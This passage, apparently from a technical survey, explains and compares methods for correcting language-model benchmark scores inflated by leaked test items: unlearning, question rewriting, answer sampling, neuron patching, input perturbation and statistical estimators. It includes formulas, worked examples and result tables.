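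Ability and recall should respond differently to these changes. If a model can answer a question because many training texts support the answer, the order of the texts should make little difference, and every version should be confident. Recall of a single leaked item depends more on when the model saw it. So if one version gives a right answer with high confidence and another does not, the answer is more likely to come from memory.

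Let *p* be the probability that the contaminated model gives to the right answer. The correction that the evaluator needs is the ratio

*α = clean model's probability for the right answer / p*

so *α* is 1 if the leak made no difference and near 0 if the model would have had almost no chance without it. The clean probability is unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate *α* from the standard deviation *σ* of the right answer's probability across the five versions:

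*estimated α = 1 − 2σ, if p is at least T; otherwise 1*

The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the estimate stays between 0 and 1. The threshold *T* lets the evaluator leave items uncorrected when the model already gives the right answer a low probability. With *T* = 0, the correction applies to every item.

The method then multiplies the right answer's probability by the estimated *α* and shares out what it has taken away among the wrong options, in proportion to the probabilities they already had. For a wrong option with probability *q*,

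*corrected probability = q × (1 − αp) / (1 − p)*

An evaluator can use these corrected probabilities in two ways. Output correction, which Sun and colleagues call debiasing, scores them directly and leaves the weights alone. Unlearning fine-tunes the contaminated model to reproduce them on every benchmark item, by minimizing the average of

*−Σ corrected probability × log(model's probability), summed over the options*

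This loss is lowest when the model gives exactly the corrected probabilities. If an item's estimated *α* is 1, its target is the model's existing probabilities, so in principle training doesn't change them.

### One item by hand

Suppose four versions of the contaminated model give "45 meters" a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.4. The mean is 0.8, so

*σ = √((4 × 0.1² + 0.4²)/5) = √0.04 = 0.2*

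and the estimated *α* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The evaluator is testing one of the confident versions, whose probabilities appear in the second column.

| Option | Contaminated model | Calculation | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 meters | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.46/0.10 | 0.092 |
| 30 meters | 0.03 | 0.03 × 0.46/0.10 | 0.138 |
| 45 meters (right) | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.90 | 0.540 |
| 90 meters | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.46/0.10 | 0.230 |

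The clean model in this example gives the right answer a probability of 0.60, so the estimate of 0.54 is slightly low. This doesn't change the score because 45 meters is still the most likely option. If two of the five versions had given 45 meters only 0.2, *σ* would be 0.34 and the corrected probability would be 0.28. The probability of 90 meters would then rise to 0.36, and the item would count as wrong.

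### Results on MMLU-Pro and MATH

Sun and colleagues tested UBD on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on a multiple-choice version of MATH. They randomly split each benchmark in half. The contaminated models, based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on one half and about 110,000 additional examples. The clean models trained on the other half and the same additional examples, so that both kinds of model had practiced the same type of question. The researchers trained five versions of each with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

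The clean model's score can't serve as the target on the half it trained on. The contaminated model never saw that half, so the target there is its own score before treatment. Each cell below gives accuracy on the leaked half, then on the unseen half.

| Leaked / unseen accuracy (%) | Llama, MMLU-Pro | Qwen, MMLU-Pro | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 43.4 / 42.2 | 44.8 / 46.0 | 55.3 / 54.6 | 65.8 / 65.4 |
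| Contaminated model | 60.6 / 42.2 | 69.4 / 46.0 | 77.4 / 54.6 | 85.6 / 65.4 |
| Unlearning, threshold 0 | 52.1 / 33.3 | 57.5 / 38.0 | 65.3 / 47.8 | 75.6 / 58.4 |
| Unlearning, threshold 0.5 | 52.0 / 33.1 | 57.2 / 38.4 | 65.3 / 48.5 | 73.0 / 58.5 |
| Output correction, threshold 0 | 43.7 / 30.0 | 51.2 / 33.3 | 56.8 / 36.1 | 69.4 / 50.1 |
| Output correction, threshold 0.5 | 51.7 / 36.4 | 54.9 / 36.6 | 59.9 / 39.1 | 70.9 / 51.6 |

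With a threshold of 0, unlearning removed about half the inflation on leaked items in all four cases. It also lowered accuracy by between 6.8 and 8.9 points on items the model had never seen, where accuracy should not have dropped at all. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell no more on the leaked half, where there was recall to remove, than on the unseen half (8.5 points against 8.9).

Output correction on the same model came within 0.3 points of the clean score on leaked items but lost 12.2 points on the unseen half, so the score for the whole benchmark would have been about 6 points too low. In the same comparison, Chai and colleagues' test-time method, which needs a reference model, was off by 0.7 points on leaked items and lost 10.2 points on unseen ones.

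Sun and colleagues expect *σ* to be close to zero on items that did not leak, so the unseen half should have lost little. The losses there mean that the five versions often disagreed on unseen items too. This isn't surprising for hard questions, where a small difference between training runs can change a model's answer. The researchers' estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the true *α* when the threshold was above 0.5, while the correlation for the answer's log-probability hardly exceeded 0.4. So the spread carries information about memorization, but it also reflects ordinary uncertainty, and the method treats both as recall.

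The unlearned model does not exactly match the corrected probabilities it was trained on, which is a separate source of error. At threshold 0 for Llama on MMLU-Pro, these targets would have scored 43.7% on leaked items, but the model trained on them scored 52.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 raised the targets' scores by 8 points on the leaked half and 6.4 on the unseen half, but the unlearned model's scores barely changed. Sun and colleagues describe unlearning as robust to the threshold, but the result may also mean that the model did not follow its targets closely.

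UBD does better at what it was designed to do, which is match the clean model on individual items. Its designers measure the match with KL divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. On leaked MMLU-Pro items, unlearning reduced the contaminated Llama model's average divergence from the clean model from 0.84 to 0.52. Paraphrasing the questions and shuffling the options gave almost the same accuracy, 51.8%, but raised the divergence to 0.96. Unlearning also lowered the divergence in the other three cases, to between 0.37 and 0.61. Even so, the probability that the unlearned models assigned to the right answer differed from the clean model's by 17 to 22 percentage points on average, which is too much to rely on for a single item.

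### When the two errors cancel

Averaging the two halves of MMLU-Pro makes the unlearned Llama model look much more accurate than it is on either half. Its average is (52.1 + 33.3)/2 = 42.7%, and the true figure is (43.4 + 42.2)/2 = 42.8%. These differ by only 0.1 points because the unlearned model's score is 8.7 points too high on one half and 8.9 points too low on the other, and the two errors nearly cancel.

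This agreement depends on half the benchmark having leaked. The next table is calculated from the published figures, not measured. It assumes that the accuracies on leaked and unseen items do not change with the leaked share.

| Share leaked | True score | Untreated score | Unlearned baseline | Error, untreated | Error, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 0 | −8.9 |
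| 10% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 35.2% | +1.7 | −7.1 |
| 25% | 42.5% | 46.8% | 38.0% | +4.3 | −4.5 |
| 50% | 42.8% | 51.4% | 42.7% | +8.6 | −0.1 |
| 100% | 43.4% | 60.6% | 52.1% | +17.2 | +8.7 |

If a tenth of the benchmark had leaked, the unlearned baseline would be about 7 points too low, and the contaminated score would be more accurate. On these figures, unlearning makes the total more accurate only if more than about 26% of the items leaked. UBD is meant for evaluators who don't know what share leaked.

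The other three cases follow the same pattern. With half the items leaked, the totals at threshold 0 are 1.4 to 2.4 points too high, although the score on each half is off by at least 6.8 points. With a tenth leaked, the same calculation gives totals 5 to 6 points too low, while the untreated scores would be only about 2 points too high. In practice the errors would probably change with the size of the leak, because a model trained on fewer leaked items may memorize them differently. Nobody has published UBD results for a small leak.

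### What the correction can't do

UBD can only lower the probability of the right answer or leave it unchanged, since the estimated *α* never exceeds 1. On unseen items, random disagreement therefore lowers accuracy, because no errors in the other direction can offset it. UBD also cannot account for cases where contamination made the model worse. Wei and colleagues found that their contaminated Hubble models did worse than the clean ones on unseen items from WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. The true *α* for such items would often be above 1.

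The method could also fail on the items a model memorized best. If a question appeared hundreds of times in the training data, all five versions might give the right answer a probability close to 1. The spread would be near zero, as it is for an easy question, and the method would leave the inflated answer in place. The published test provides little evidence about this, because the contaminated models still got between 14% and 39% of the leaked items wrong.

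The correction uses the answer key to set the training targets, including those for items the model has never seen. Because the targets lower only the right option's probability, the model might learn to avoid right answers in general. This could be one reason the unlearned Llama model scored 33.1% on unseen MMLU-Pro items at threshold 0.5, below the 36.4% its targets would have scored.

The formula also needs a short list of options with known probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a written proof, a computer program or a task with many steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that a similar correction could work at each token of a longer answer, but they haven't tested this. The correction would have to account for the many ways of writing a correct answer.

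Outside evaluators usually can't use UBD, because it uses five versions of a model and developers release only one. Sun and colleagues propose that developers release several sets of LoRA weights, which are small. That would work if the benchmark leaked during fine-tuning. If it leaked during pretraining, each version would need its own pretraining run, and five runs would take more compute than retraining one reference model. The developer would save only the work of finding and removing the leaked items.

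UBD's results so far come from 3-billion-parameter models where the benchmark leaked during fine-tuning. The closest evidence on pretraining leaks concerns copied book passages and invented biographies. Wei and colleagues applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to their largest contaminated Hubble model. None matched the clean model on the forget set without also damaging knowledge of similar texts that the model was supposed to retain.

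## Blocking recall at test time

An evaluator can also leave the contaminated model's weights unchanged and intervene only while it answers the benchmark. Some of these methods need only the model's answers, so they work on commercial models whose weights are secret. Others also use the base model that a developer fine-tuned to produce the model under test. As with unlearning, a stronger intervention lowers the score further, and the evaluator needs a clean model's score to determine how strong the intervention should be.

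| Method | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Question rewriting | The wording or story of the question | Answers, and token probabilities if a detector selects the items |
| TED | Which sampled answers count toward the score | Many answers to each question |
| Neuron patching | The activity of a few thousand neurons | The tested model's internals and its base model |
| DeconIEP | The numbers that represent the question's words | The tested model's internals and its base model |

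### Rewriting the question

If a model recalls an answer from the wording of a question, rewording the question may prevent this. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) automates the rewording. A Min-K% detector flags items that the model has probably seen, GPT-4 rewrites them, and the detector checks the new versions. Each item can be rewritten up to three times. For GSM8K, GPT-4 changes the story but keeps every number and step, so a problem about eggs might become one about candies. For MMLU, it rewords the question and options but keeps names and numbers, because a larger change could alter the correct answer.

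The researchers tested this on a Llama-2-7B model that they had trained on half of each benchmark.

| Items | GSM8K | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 40.1% | 87.5% |
| Leaked, flagged items rewritten | 30.9% | 70.9% |
| Leaked, all items rewritten | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Unseen | 18.6% | 53.6% |

If the unseen items show what the model would have scored without the leak, rewriting the flagged items removed a little under half of the inflation. The detector missed many leaked items, but even rewriting every item left the scores 8 to 10 points too high. Some of what the model memorized probably doesn't depend on wording, as in Chai and colleagues' test with paraphrases. The GSM8K rewrites also keep the original calculation.

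Rewriting can also change how hard a question is. To check for this, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested the original Llama-2-7B on both versions. Its score rose from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and fell from 45.7% to 44.0% on MMLU, so average difficulty seems to have changed little. For Phi-3-mini, a public model with an unknown training history, the result depended heavily on the detector. Its score on the MMLU sample fell from 73.3% to 68.4% when GPT-4 rewrote only the items the detector flagged, and to 61.8% when GPT-4 rewrote all of them.

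*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) paraphrases each item and translates it into another language and back. A language model discards versions whose meaning has changed, and an automatic similarity measure picks the remaining version least like the original. In one experiment, the researchers imitated contamination by placing each test item and its answer in the prompt of an early OpenAI model. On GSM8K, rewriting lowered the score from 64.3% to 50.7%, but the model scored only 12.3% when the prompt contained a different example. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, rewriting lowered the score from 92% to 75%, although the model scored 90% with a different example in the prompt. The same procedure can therefore lower scores too little on one benchmark and too much on another. The sizes of these errors may differ for real leaks, because copying from a prompt is easier than recalling something from training.

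### Whether rewritten items still measure the same thing

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting benchmarks on ten models and five benchmarks. They first used three detectors to look for existing contamination, then fine-tuned each model on the benchmark. Their two measures compare results item by item:

*fidelity = share of items on which the clean model's result is the same before and after rewriting*

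*resistance = share of rewritten items on which the clean and contaminated models have the same result*

A result here is whether an answer is right or wrong. An ideal rewrite would score close to 1 on both measures. The table gives averages for MMLU. In the mild leak, the models trained once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and in the heavy leak they trained three times on the benchmark alone.

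| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, heavy leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Inference-Time Decontamination | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Six kinds of edit combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions requiring analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

None of the strategies meant to preserve a question's meaning had significantly higher resistance than the original on all five benchmarks. No strategy of any kind combined high fidelity with high resistance. Writing new questions came closest to eliminating the effect of the leak, but it changed the clean model's result on about a third of the items. One rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another replaced a question about the products of a chemical reaction with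 one comparing that reaction to others of the same type.

A rewritten question can have low fidelity even if it still tests the same thing. Reordering MMLU's options gave a fidelity of 0.814, although the questions and answers were the same. The models evidently change some answers for trivial reasons, which probably lowers the fidelity of other rewrites too. Resistance has a similar problem, because the contaminated models had extra fine-tuning that the clean ones lacked, and this alone could change some answers. These measures are most useful for estimating which items the model would have answered correctly. They are less informative about the total score, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

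### Discarding the most likely answer

TED, the repeated-sampling technique that overcorrected on MMLU in the opening section's example, comes from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*. It relies on the tendency of a model that has memorized a solution to produce nearly the same text every time. The evaluator first generates an answer *s₀* by always taking the most probable token, then samples 50 more answers with some randomness. TED keeps only the samples for which

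*edit distance(s, s₀) > 2*

where the edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. TED also removes duplicates and then scores what is left.

In one series of tests, Dong and colleagues varied how often the model had seen the leaked items. The model scored 21.9% without any exposure, so an accurate correction would give about that figure in every row.

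| Exposures | Raw score | Score with TED |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 20.9% |
| 1 | 25.7% | 24.1% |
| 7 | 55.3% | 36.4% |
| 14 | 84.6% | 32.1% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 30.8% |

TED removed most of the inflation after 20 exposures and lowered the clean model's score by only one point. The corrected score was least accurate after seven exposures, probably because the model could then reproduce many solutions from memory with small variations, which TED doesn't remove.

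The method makes more sense for long answers than for short ones. If a model gives each token of a solution a probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling the same 100 tokens again is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so repetition suggests memorization. For a one-token answer, the chance is 95%. A model that understands falling bodies will repeatedly answer "45" to the stone question, and discarding the repeated answer would leave only its rare mistakes. This may explain some of the overcorrection in multiple-choice tests. When Chai and colleagues applied TED to a Mistral model that had seen leaked MMLU items five times, its score fell from 99.5% to 7.4%, below the 45.1% scored by its uncontaminated counterpart.

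TED and rewriting can also give very different estimates for the same model. Dong and colleagues found that a 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 72.5% on HumanEval, and 59.6% with TED. When they changed the function definitions and example tests and translated the instructions into other languages, it scored 46.8%. Translation may have made the tasks harder, which could explain part of the 13-point difference between the two estimates.

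### Replacing the activity of shortcut neurons

Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, try to find the parts of a model that produce recalled answers. They fine-tune one copy of a base model on leaked items and another on unrelated data, and measure how much each neuron's activity differs between the copies. They then take groups of 512 neurons, replace their activity with the base model's, and rank the groups by

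*causal score = accuracy lost by the contaminated copy + 1 − accuracy lost by the clean copy*

A high score means the replacement lowers performance much more in the contaminated copy than in the clean one. The researchers call the 5,000 highest-ranked neurons, about 1.4% of those in Llama-2-7B, shortcut neurons. To test a model, the evaluator runs the base model on the same text, copies the activity of its shortcut neurons into the tested model, generates one token, and repeats. Finding the neurons took 78 hours on three A100 processors for each type of model.

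The number 5,000 came from a comparison with a clean model. At 5,000 neurons, the contaminated copy's accuracy had fallen to roughly the clean copy's level, and after 20,000 both copies got worse.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on half of the GSM8K test set. The last column gives accuracy on a separate set of math problems, used as a reference.

| Fine-tuning data | Before patching | After patching | Other problems |
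|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Leaked items, seen once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Leaked items, seen five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 23.7% |
| GSM8K's training split | 35.0% | 28.5% | 24.6% |

Patching lowered the score of the model that had seen the leaked items five times by about 50 points. The score was still about 10 points too high compared with the model trained only on general instructions.

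The last row is harder to interpret. This model had trained on GSM8K's official training problems and none of the test items, yet patching lowered its score by 6.5 points. Mistral and LLaMA-3 models trained the same way lost 4.3 and 4.6 points. Zhu, Tu and colleagues argue that patching removed an unfair advantage, because the model had learned the benchmark's fixed format. Their results on MAWPS, another set of school mathematics problems, give this some support. Patching raised the same Llama-2 model's score there from 39.9% to 45.2%, so it does not seem to have damaged arithmetic in general. But the training had also taught the model something useful beyond GSM8K, since it did better on MAWPS than the model trained on general instructions. Patching may have removed some of that useful learning along with the format advantage.

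If the evaluator counts the training split as legitimate practice, the drop is an error, because the model's counterfactual score is 35.0% and patching makes it 6.5 points too low. If the training split counts as contamination, the drop is a correction but too small. The better reference is then the model trained on general instructions, and 28.5% is about 8 points too high.

Patching also had mixed results on models that another team had contaminated with ARC-Challenge. The clean model scored 52.8%. Patching lowered the score of a model contaminated by fine-tuning from 69.8% to 53.8%, one point above the clean model. It lowered the score of a model contaminated by continued pretraining from 76.8% to 59.3%, which is still 6.5 points above. Continued pretraining had also raised the score more than fine-tuning had, so this doesn't establish that pretraining leaks are harder to block.

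### Adding small changes to the input

Chai and colleagues intervene before the model starts to process the question. Their method, DeconIEP, uses a small network called a generator to add a change *δ* to the numbers in each token's embedding:

*δ = ζ × tanh(generator's output)*

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no number can change by more than *ζ*. The researchers train the generator on 400 other items from the same benchmark, mainly to make the contaminated model's output on the changed input match the base model's output on the original. The wording stays the same, so the evaluator doesn't have to worry that an edit has changed the correct answer.

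The next table compares DeconIEP with neuron patching on items that had leaked three times, with *ζ* set to 0.001.

| Model and benchmark | Clean twin | Contaminated | Neuron patching | DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 81.8% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA-3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 69.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 68.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 41.6% | 78.5% |
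| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 66.8% | 53.3% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 38.0% | 45.8% |

DeconIEP was closer to the clean twin in five of the six cases, but the share of the inflation it removed varied widely. For LLaMA-3, it removed 88% on TruthfulQA and only 52% on MMLU. On paraphrases of the leaked MMLU questions, the treated model scored 53.7%, compared with 56.5% for its clean twin. So on MMLU, DeconIEP left much of the model's recall of the exact questions in place and slightly overcorrected on the paraphrases.

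The two teams disagree about the side effects of neuron patching. Zhu, Tu and colleagues report no significant change on unrelated tests. Their MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points, but their MAWPS scores changed by as much as 5.4, sometimes upward. Chai and colleagues contaminated models on either MMLU or TruthfulQA and tested them on the other. Neuron patching lowered scores by 5.7 to 25.6 points, with the largest loss in Qwen2.5, while DeconIEP lowered them by 0.9 to 4.1. The experiments used different leaked benchmarks and mostly different models, which could explain the disagreement. Neurons that help a model recall multiple-choice answers may also help it choose among options. An evaluator should therefore measure the damage again for each new model and benchmark.

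DeconIEP lowers scores only slightly on unrelated benchmarks, but it may lower them more on unseen items from the leaked benchmark. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, it lowered scores on such items by about 10 points.

### How the size of the change sets the score

Chai and colleagues also varied *ζ* for the contaminated LLaMA-3 model. They report residual contamination, so the scores below are the sum of that figure and the clean twin's score. For the two largest settings, the treated score could be above or below the clean one. The last two columns give the loss on an unrelated test.

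| Largest change, *ζ* | TruthfulQA score | MMLU score | Loss, TruthfulQA experiment | Loss, MMLU experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98.6% | 92.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00003 | 86.7% | 88.0% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 70.0% | 79.0% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.0003 | 57.0% | 76.0% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 53.6% | 74.1% | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.003 | 49.8% or 45.0% | 61.0% or 54.2% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 49.6% or 45.2% | 60.8% or 54.4% | 6.2 | 10.2 |
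| *Clean twin* | *47.4%* | *57.6%* | | |

An evaluator could get almost any MMLU score between 92% and about 60% by choosing *ζ*. The researchers' usual setting of 0.001 leaves the score 16.5 points too high, while 0.003 brings it within 3.4 points of the true value. They could measure these errors because they had the clean twin for comparison.

Stopping once the score levels off can leave *ζ* too small. On MMLU, the score fell by less than 5 points in total between 0.0001 and 0.001, then by at least 13 at the next setting, so someone who stopped at the first flat stretch would report about 75%. The loss on unrelated tests doesn't help much either, because it rises gradually from almost the smallest setting and doesn't show when the recall has gone. An evaluator could calibrate *ζ* on a similar model with a known leak, but the best value may differ, as it would between a model that had seen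 the items once and one that had seen them five times.

### Steering toward a base model

The leveling off could also occur because DeconIEP is trained to make the contaminated model reproduce the base model's output. If this worked perfectly, the contaminated model would get the base model's score, which is the counterfactual score only if the developer's legitimate fine-tuning had no effect on the benchmark score.

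Suppose a base model scores 45%, legitimate fine-tuning raises this to 55%, and a leak during the same fine-tuning raises it to 70%, so the inflation is 15 points. A method that perfectly imitated the base model would score 45% and estimate the inflation at 25 points, because it would also remove the 10 points of real improvement. Testing the base model directly would be an easier way to get its score.

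Chai and colleagues' experiments are poorly suited to revealing this error because their clean twins were the same base models fine-tuned on general instructions, which may have changed the scores only slightly. A stronger test would use fine-tuning that greatly improves the tested ability without leaking the benchmark, then check whether the improvement remains when recall is blocked.

Neuron patching has a milder version of the problem, because it replaces only a small share of the model's activity. Zhu, Tu and colleagues expect a contaminated model to perform "at a similar level" to its base model after patching. Their LLaMA-3 results largely fit this. The base model scored 61.0%. Eight fine-tuned versions scored between 58.9% and 90.0% before patching, and between 59.5% and 67.9% afterward. Training on GSM8K's official training split raised the score to 66.2%, and patching lowered it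 to 61.6%. But patching doesn't always erase what a model has learned since pretraining. A public mathematics model, Metamath-reproduce-7b, fell only from 64.0% to 59.0%, and Llama-2-7b-gsm8k, whose name suggests that it trained on GSM8K, went from 34.0% to 34.5%.

If the benchmark leaked during pretraining, the base model has seen it too, and steering toward that model would preserve part of the inflation. Chai and colleagues deliberately contaminated their reference models with up to 30% of the test items and found that DeconIEP's results remained largely stable, so the reference may not have to be perfectly clean. They acknowledge that heavier contamination could make DeconIEP fail. A benchmark with many copies on the web could leak in full.

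The estimate will be too high if the base model is contaminated and too low if it lacks later legitimate training. The underestimate could be large for models whose developers use extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach reasoning and tool use. A checkpoint from just before the leak would be a better reference than the original base model, but only the developer is likely to have one, and only if it knows when the leak occurred.

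## Correcting the score from estimates of memorization

An evaluator can also correct the reported score without changing the model. The Anti-Hack score from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every leaked item as wrong, so it can be far from what the model would have scored without the leak. It lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55, and its GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21%. The model had recited 80.1% of GSM8K's test items, so the 17.21% comes entirely from the other 19.9%, of which the model answered about 86% correctly. If the recited items were about as hard as the others, and none of the others had leaked, the model would also have scored about 86% on the whole test without the leak. The leak would then have inflated the score by about 5 points, rather than the 74 that the Anti-Hack score implies. A better correction needs an estimate of how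 the model would have done on the leaked items if it hadn't seen them.

### What training on an item adds

Counterfactual memorization is an item's expected score when it is in the training data minus its expected score when it is not:

*memorization of i = E[score on i | i in training] − E[score on i | i not in training]*

Here E is an average over the randomness of training, as in self-influence, and also over many possible training sets. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the idea from earlier work on classifiers. They trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. They used the same 400 models to measure the memorization of every document, taking the difference between the two groups' average accuracy on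 it.

Memorization was low for easy documents, which the models predicted well anyway, and for the hardest ones, which even models trained on them failed to learn. It was also low for text with many near-duplicates because, as with self-influence, leaving out one copy changes little.

Training hundreds of large models is infeasible, but other estimates take less compute. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on opposite halves of the data give an estimate that is right on average, though noisy for any single text. Singh used this kind of design for the 2,048 coding tasks, where averaging over many tasks reduces the noise.

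Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, need only one training run, as long as its developer saved copies of the model along the way. They borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Let *L* be the model's average performance on a group of texts that it trained on at a known step, and *H* its average performance on held-out texts. Then

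*effect of training on the group = (L after − L before) − (H after − H before)*

Suppose accuracy on a batch of leaked items is 40% just before the model sees them and 58% at the end of training, while accuracy on held-out items rises from 42% to 50%. The leak added 18 − 8 = 10 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 8 points, because the leaked items were slightly harder to begin with. The method assumes that without the leak, accuracy on both groups would have risen by the same amount.

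Lesci and colleagues applied this method to the Pythia models, measuring the probability of the text instead of accuracy. Larger models memorized more, and their memorization lasted longer. The pattern in a 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in a 12-billion-parameter one. However, the method gives only averages for groups of texts, not estimates for single items, and the evaluator has to know when the model was trained on them.

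### Spiking the training data

Wei and colleagues propose the most complete method for correcting a benchmark score, which is to "spike" the training data. Before training, the developer inserts some randomly chosen test items a known number of times and keeps others out. Because the developer knows exactly which of these items the model saw, they can use the items after training to calibrate two predictors.

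The memorization predictor estimates the probability *m* that an item leaked. It starts from a detector's score *s*, such as Min-K%++, and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

*m = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))*

The developer chooses *a* and *b* so that the curve fits the spiked and held-out items. This procedure is called Platt scaling.

The correctness predictor estimates the probability *c* that the model would have answered the item correctly without the leak. Wei and colleagues' best version uses a second language model, Qwen3 8B, and treats its confidence in the right answer as a guide to difficulty. It converts that confidence in the same way, using only items that the tested model never saw.

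Let *y* be 1 if the tested model answered an item correctly and 0 if it did not, and let *n* be the number of items. Wei and colleagues compare four estimators of the counterfactual score:

*naive = Σ y / n*

*inverse propensity weighting = Σ (1 − m)y / Σ (1 − m)*

*imputation = Σ c / n*

*combined = Σ [mc + (1 − m)y] / n*

The naive estimator is the raw score. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW), a technique from causal inference, gives an item less weight the more likely it is to have leaked. Imputation adds up predicted answers instead of the tested model's actual ones. The combined estimator relies on the actual answer when an item is probably clean and on the prediction when it has probably leaked.

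The table works through an invented benchmark of five items, where the first is the question about the falling stone.

| Item | Answer correct, *y* | Probably leaked, *m* | Correct without leak, *c* | Combined credit, *mc + (1 − m)y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 + 0.90 = 0.97 |
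| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.00 = 0.04 |

The credits add up to 2.81, so the combined estimate is 56%. The raw score is 80%, IPW gives 65%, and imputation gives 50%.

The combined estimator works well only if the memorization predictor can clearly separate leaked items from clean ones. Suppose it gives every item in a group the same *m*, and that this is in fact the share that leaked. If the model answers a share *a* of the leaked items correctly and would have answered a share *c* of all the items correctly without the leak, then

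*inflation before correction = m(a − c)*

*inflation after correction = m(1 − m)(a − c)*

In the earlier example, 30% of the 500 items had leaked, and the model answered 95% of the leaked items and 45% of the clean ones correctly. A predictor that gave every item 0.3 would reduce the inflation only from 15 points to 10.5. One that gave every leaked item 1 and every clean item 0 would remove all of the inflation.

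### Results on the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the largest pair of Hubble models. They calibrated on half of the inserted and held-out items and drew 1,000 test sets from the other half, each with 500 items, 30% of which were leaked. They then compared each estimate with the clean twin's accuracy on the same items. The table gives the root-mean-square error for MMLU in percentage points. The last three columns cover heavy leaks, with 64 or 256 copies of each leaked item, and each column covers leaked items of one difficulty for the clean twin (easy, medium or hard).

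| Estimator | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Medium items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| IPW | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When the leak was heavy and random, the combined estimator reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 1.8. With single copies, the raw score was off by only 1.8 points, and no estimator did much better.

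IPW left 6.4 points of error in the heavy random leak, although Min-K%++ separated the leaked items from clean ones almost perfectly. One likely reason is that the calibration set also included items inserted only once, which look much like clean items. A curve fitted to that mixture may not give heavily leaked items a high enough probability.

The best estimator also varies between benchmarks. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, a heavy random leak gave the raw score an error of 24.0 points. The combined estimator reduced this to 9.1, and imputation to 1.4. The combined estimator's error also depends on the choice of second model. On the heavy random MMLU leak, it was 1.8 points with Qwen3 8B and 9.6 with Llama 3.1. A developer could catch a poor choice by checking the predictions against clean items held back from calibration.

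### When leaked items are easier or harder than the rest

Difficulty matters because a leak inflates the score only on items that the model would otherwise have got wrong. With 30% of the items leaked, inflation can't exceed 30 points. The raw score's error in the hard case was 29.2 points, so the leak turned nearly every leaked item from wrong to right.

Like the filtering described earlier, IPW can't correct this, because the remaining items don't represent the whole benchmark when the hard ones have leaked. If the easy items have leaked, IPW lowers a score that was nearly correct.

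The combined estimator can in principle handle both cases, but only if the correctness predictor can distinguish easy items from hard ones. The errors in the table suggest that it could do so only weakly. The combined estimator gave each leaked item an average of about 0.5 of a correct answer in the hard case, where the right figure was close to 0, and about 0.6 in the easy case, where it was close to 1. Imputation did better in the hard case because it did not use the inflated answers, but it was still off by 10.5 points.

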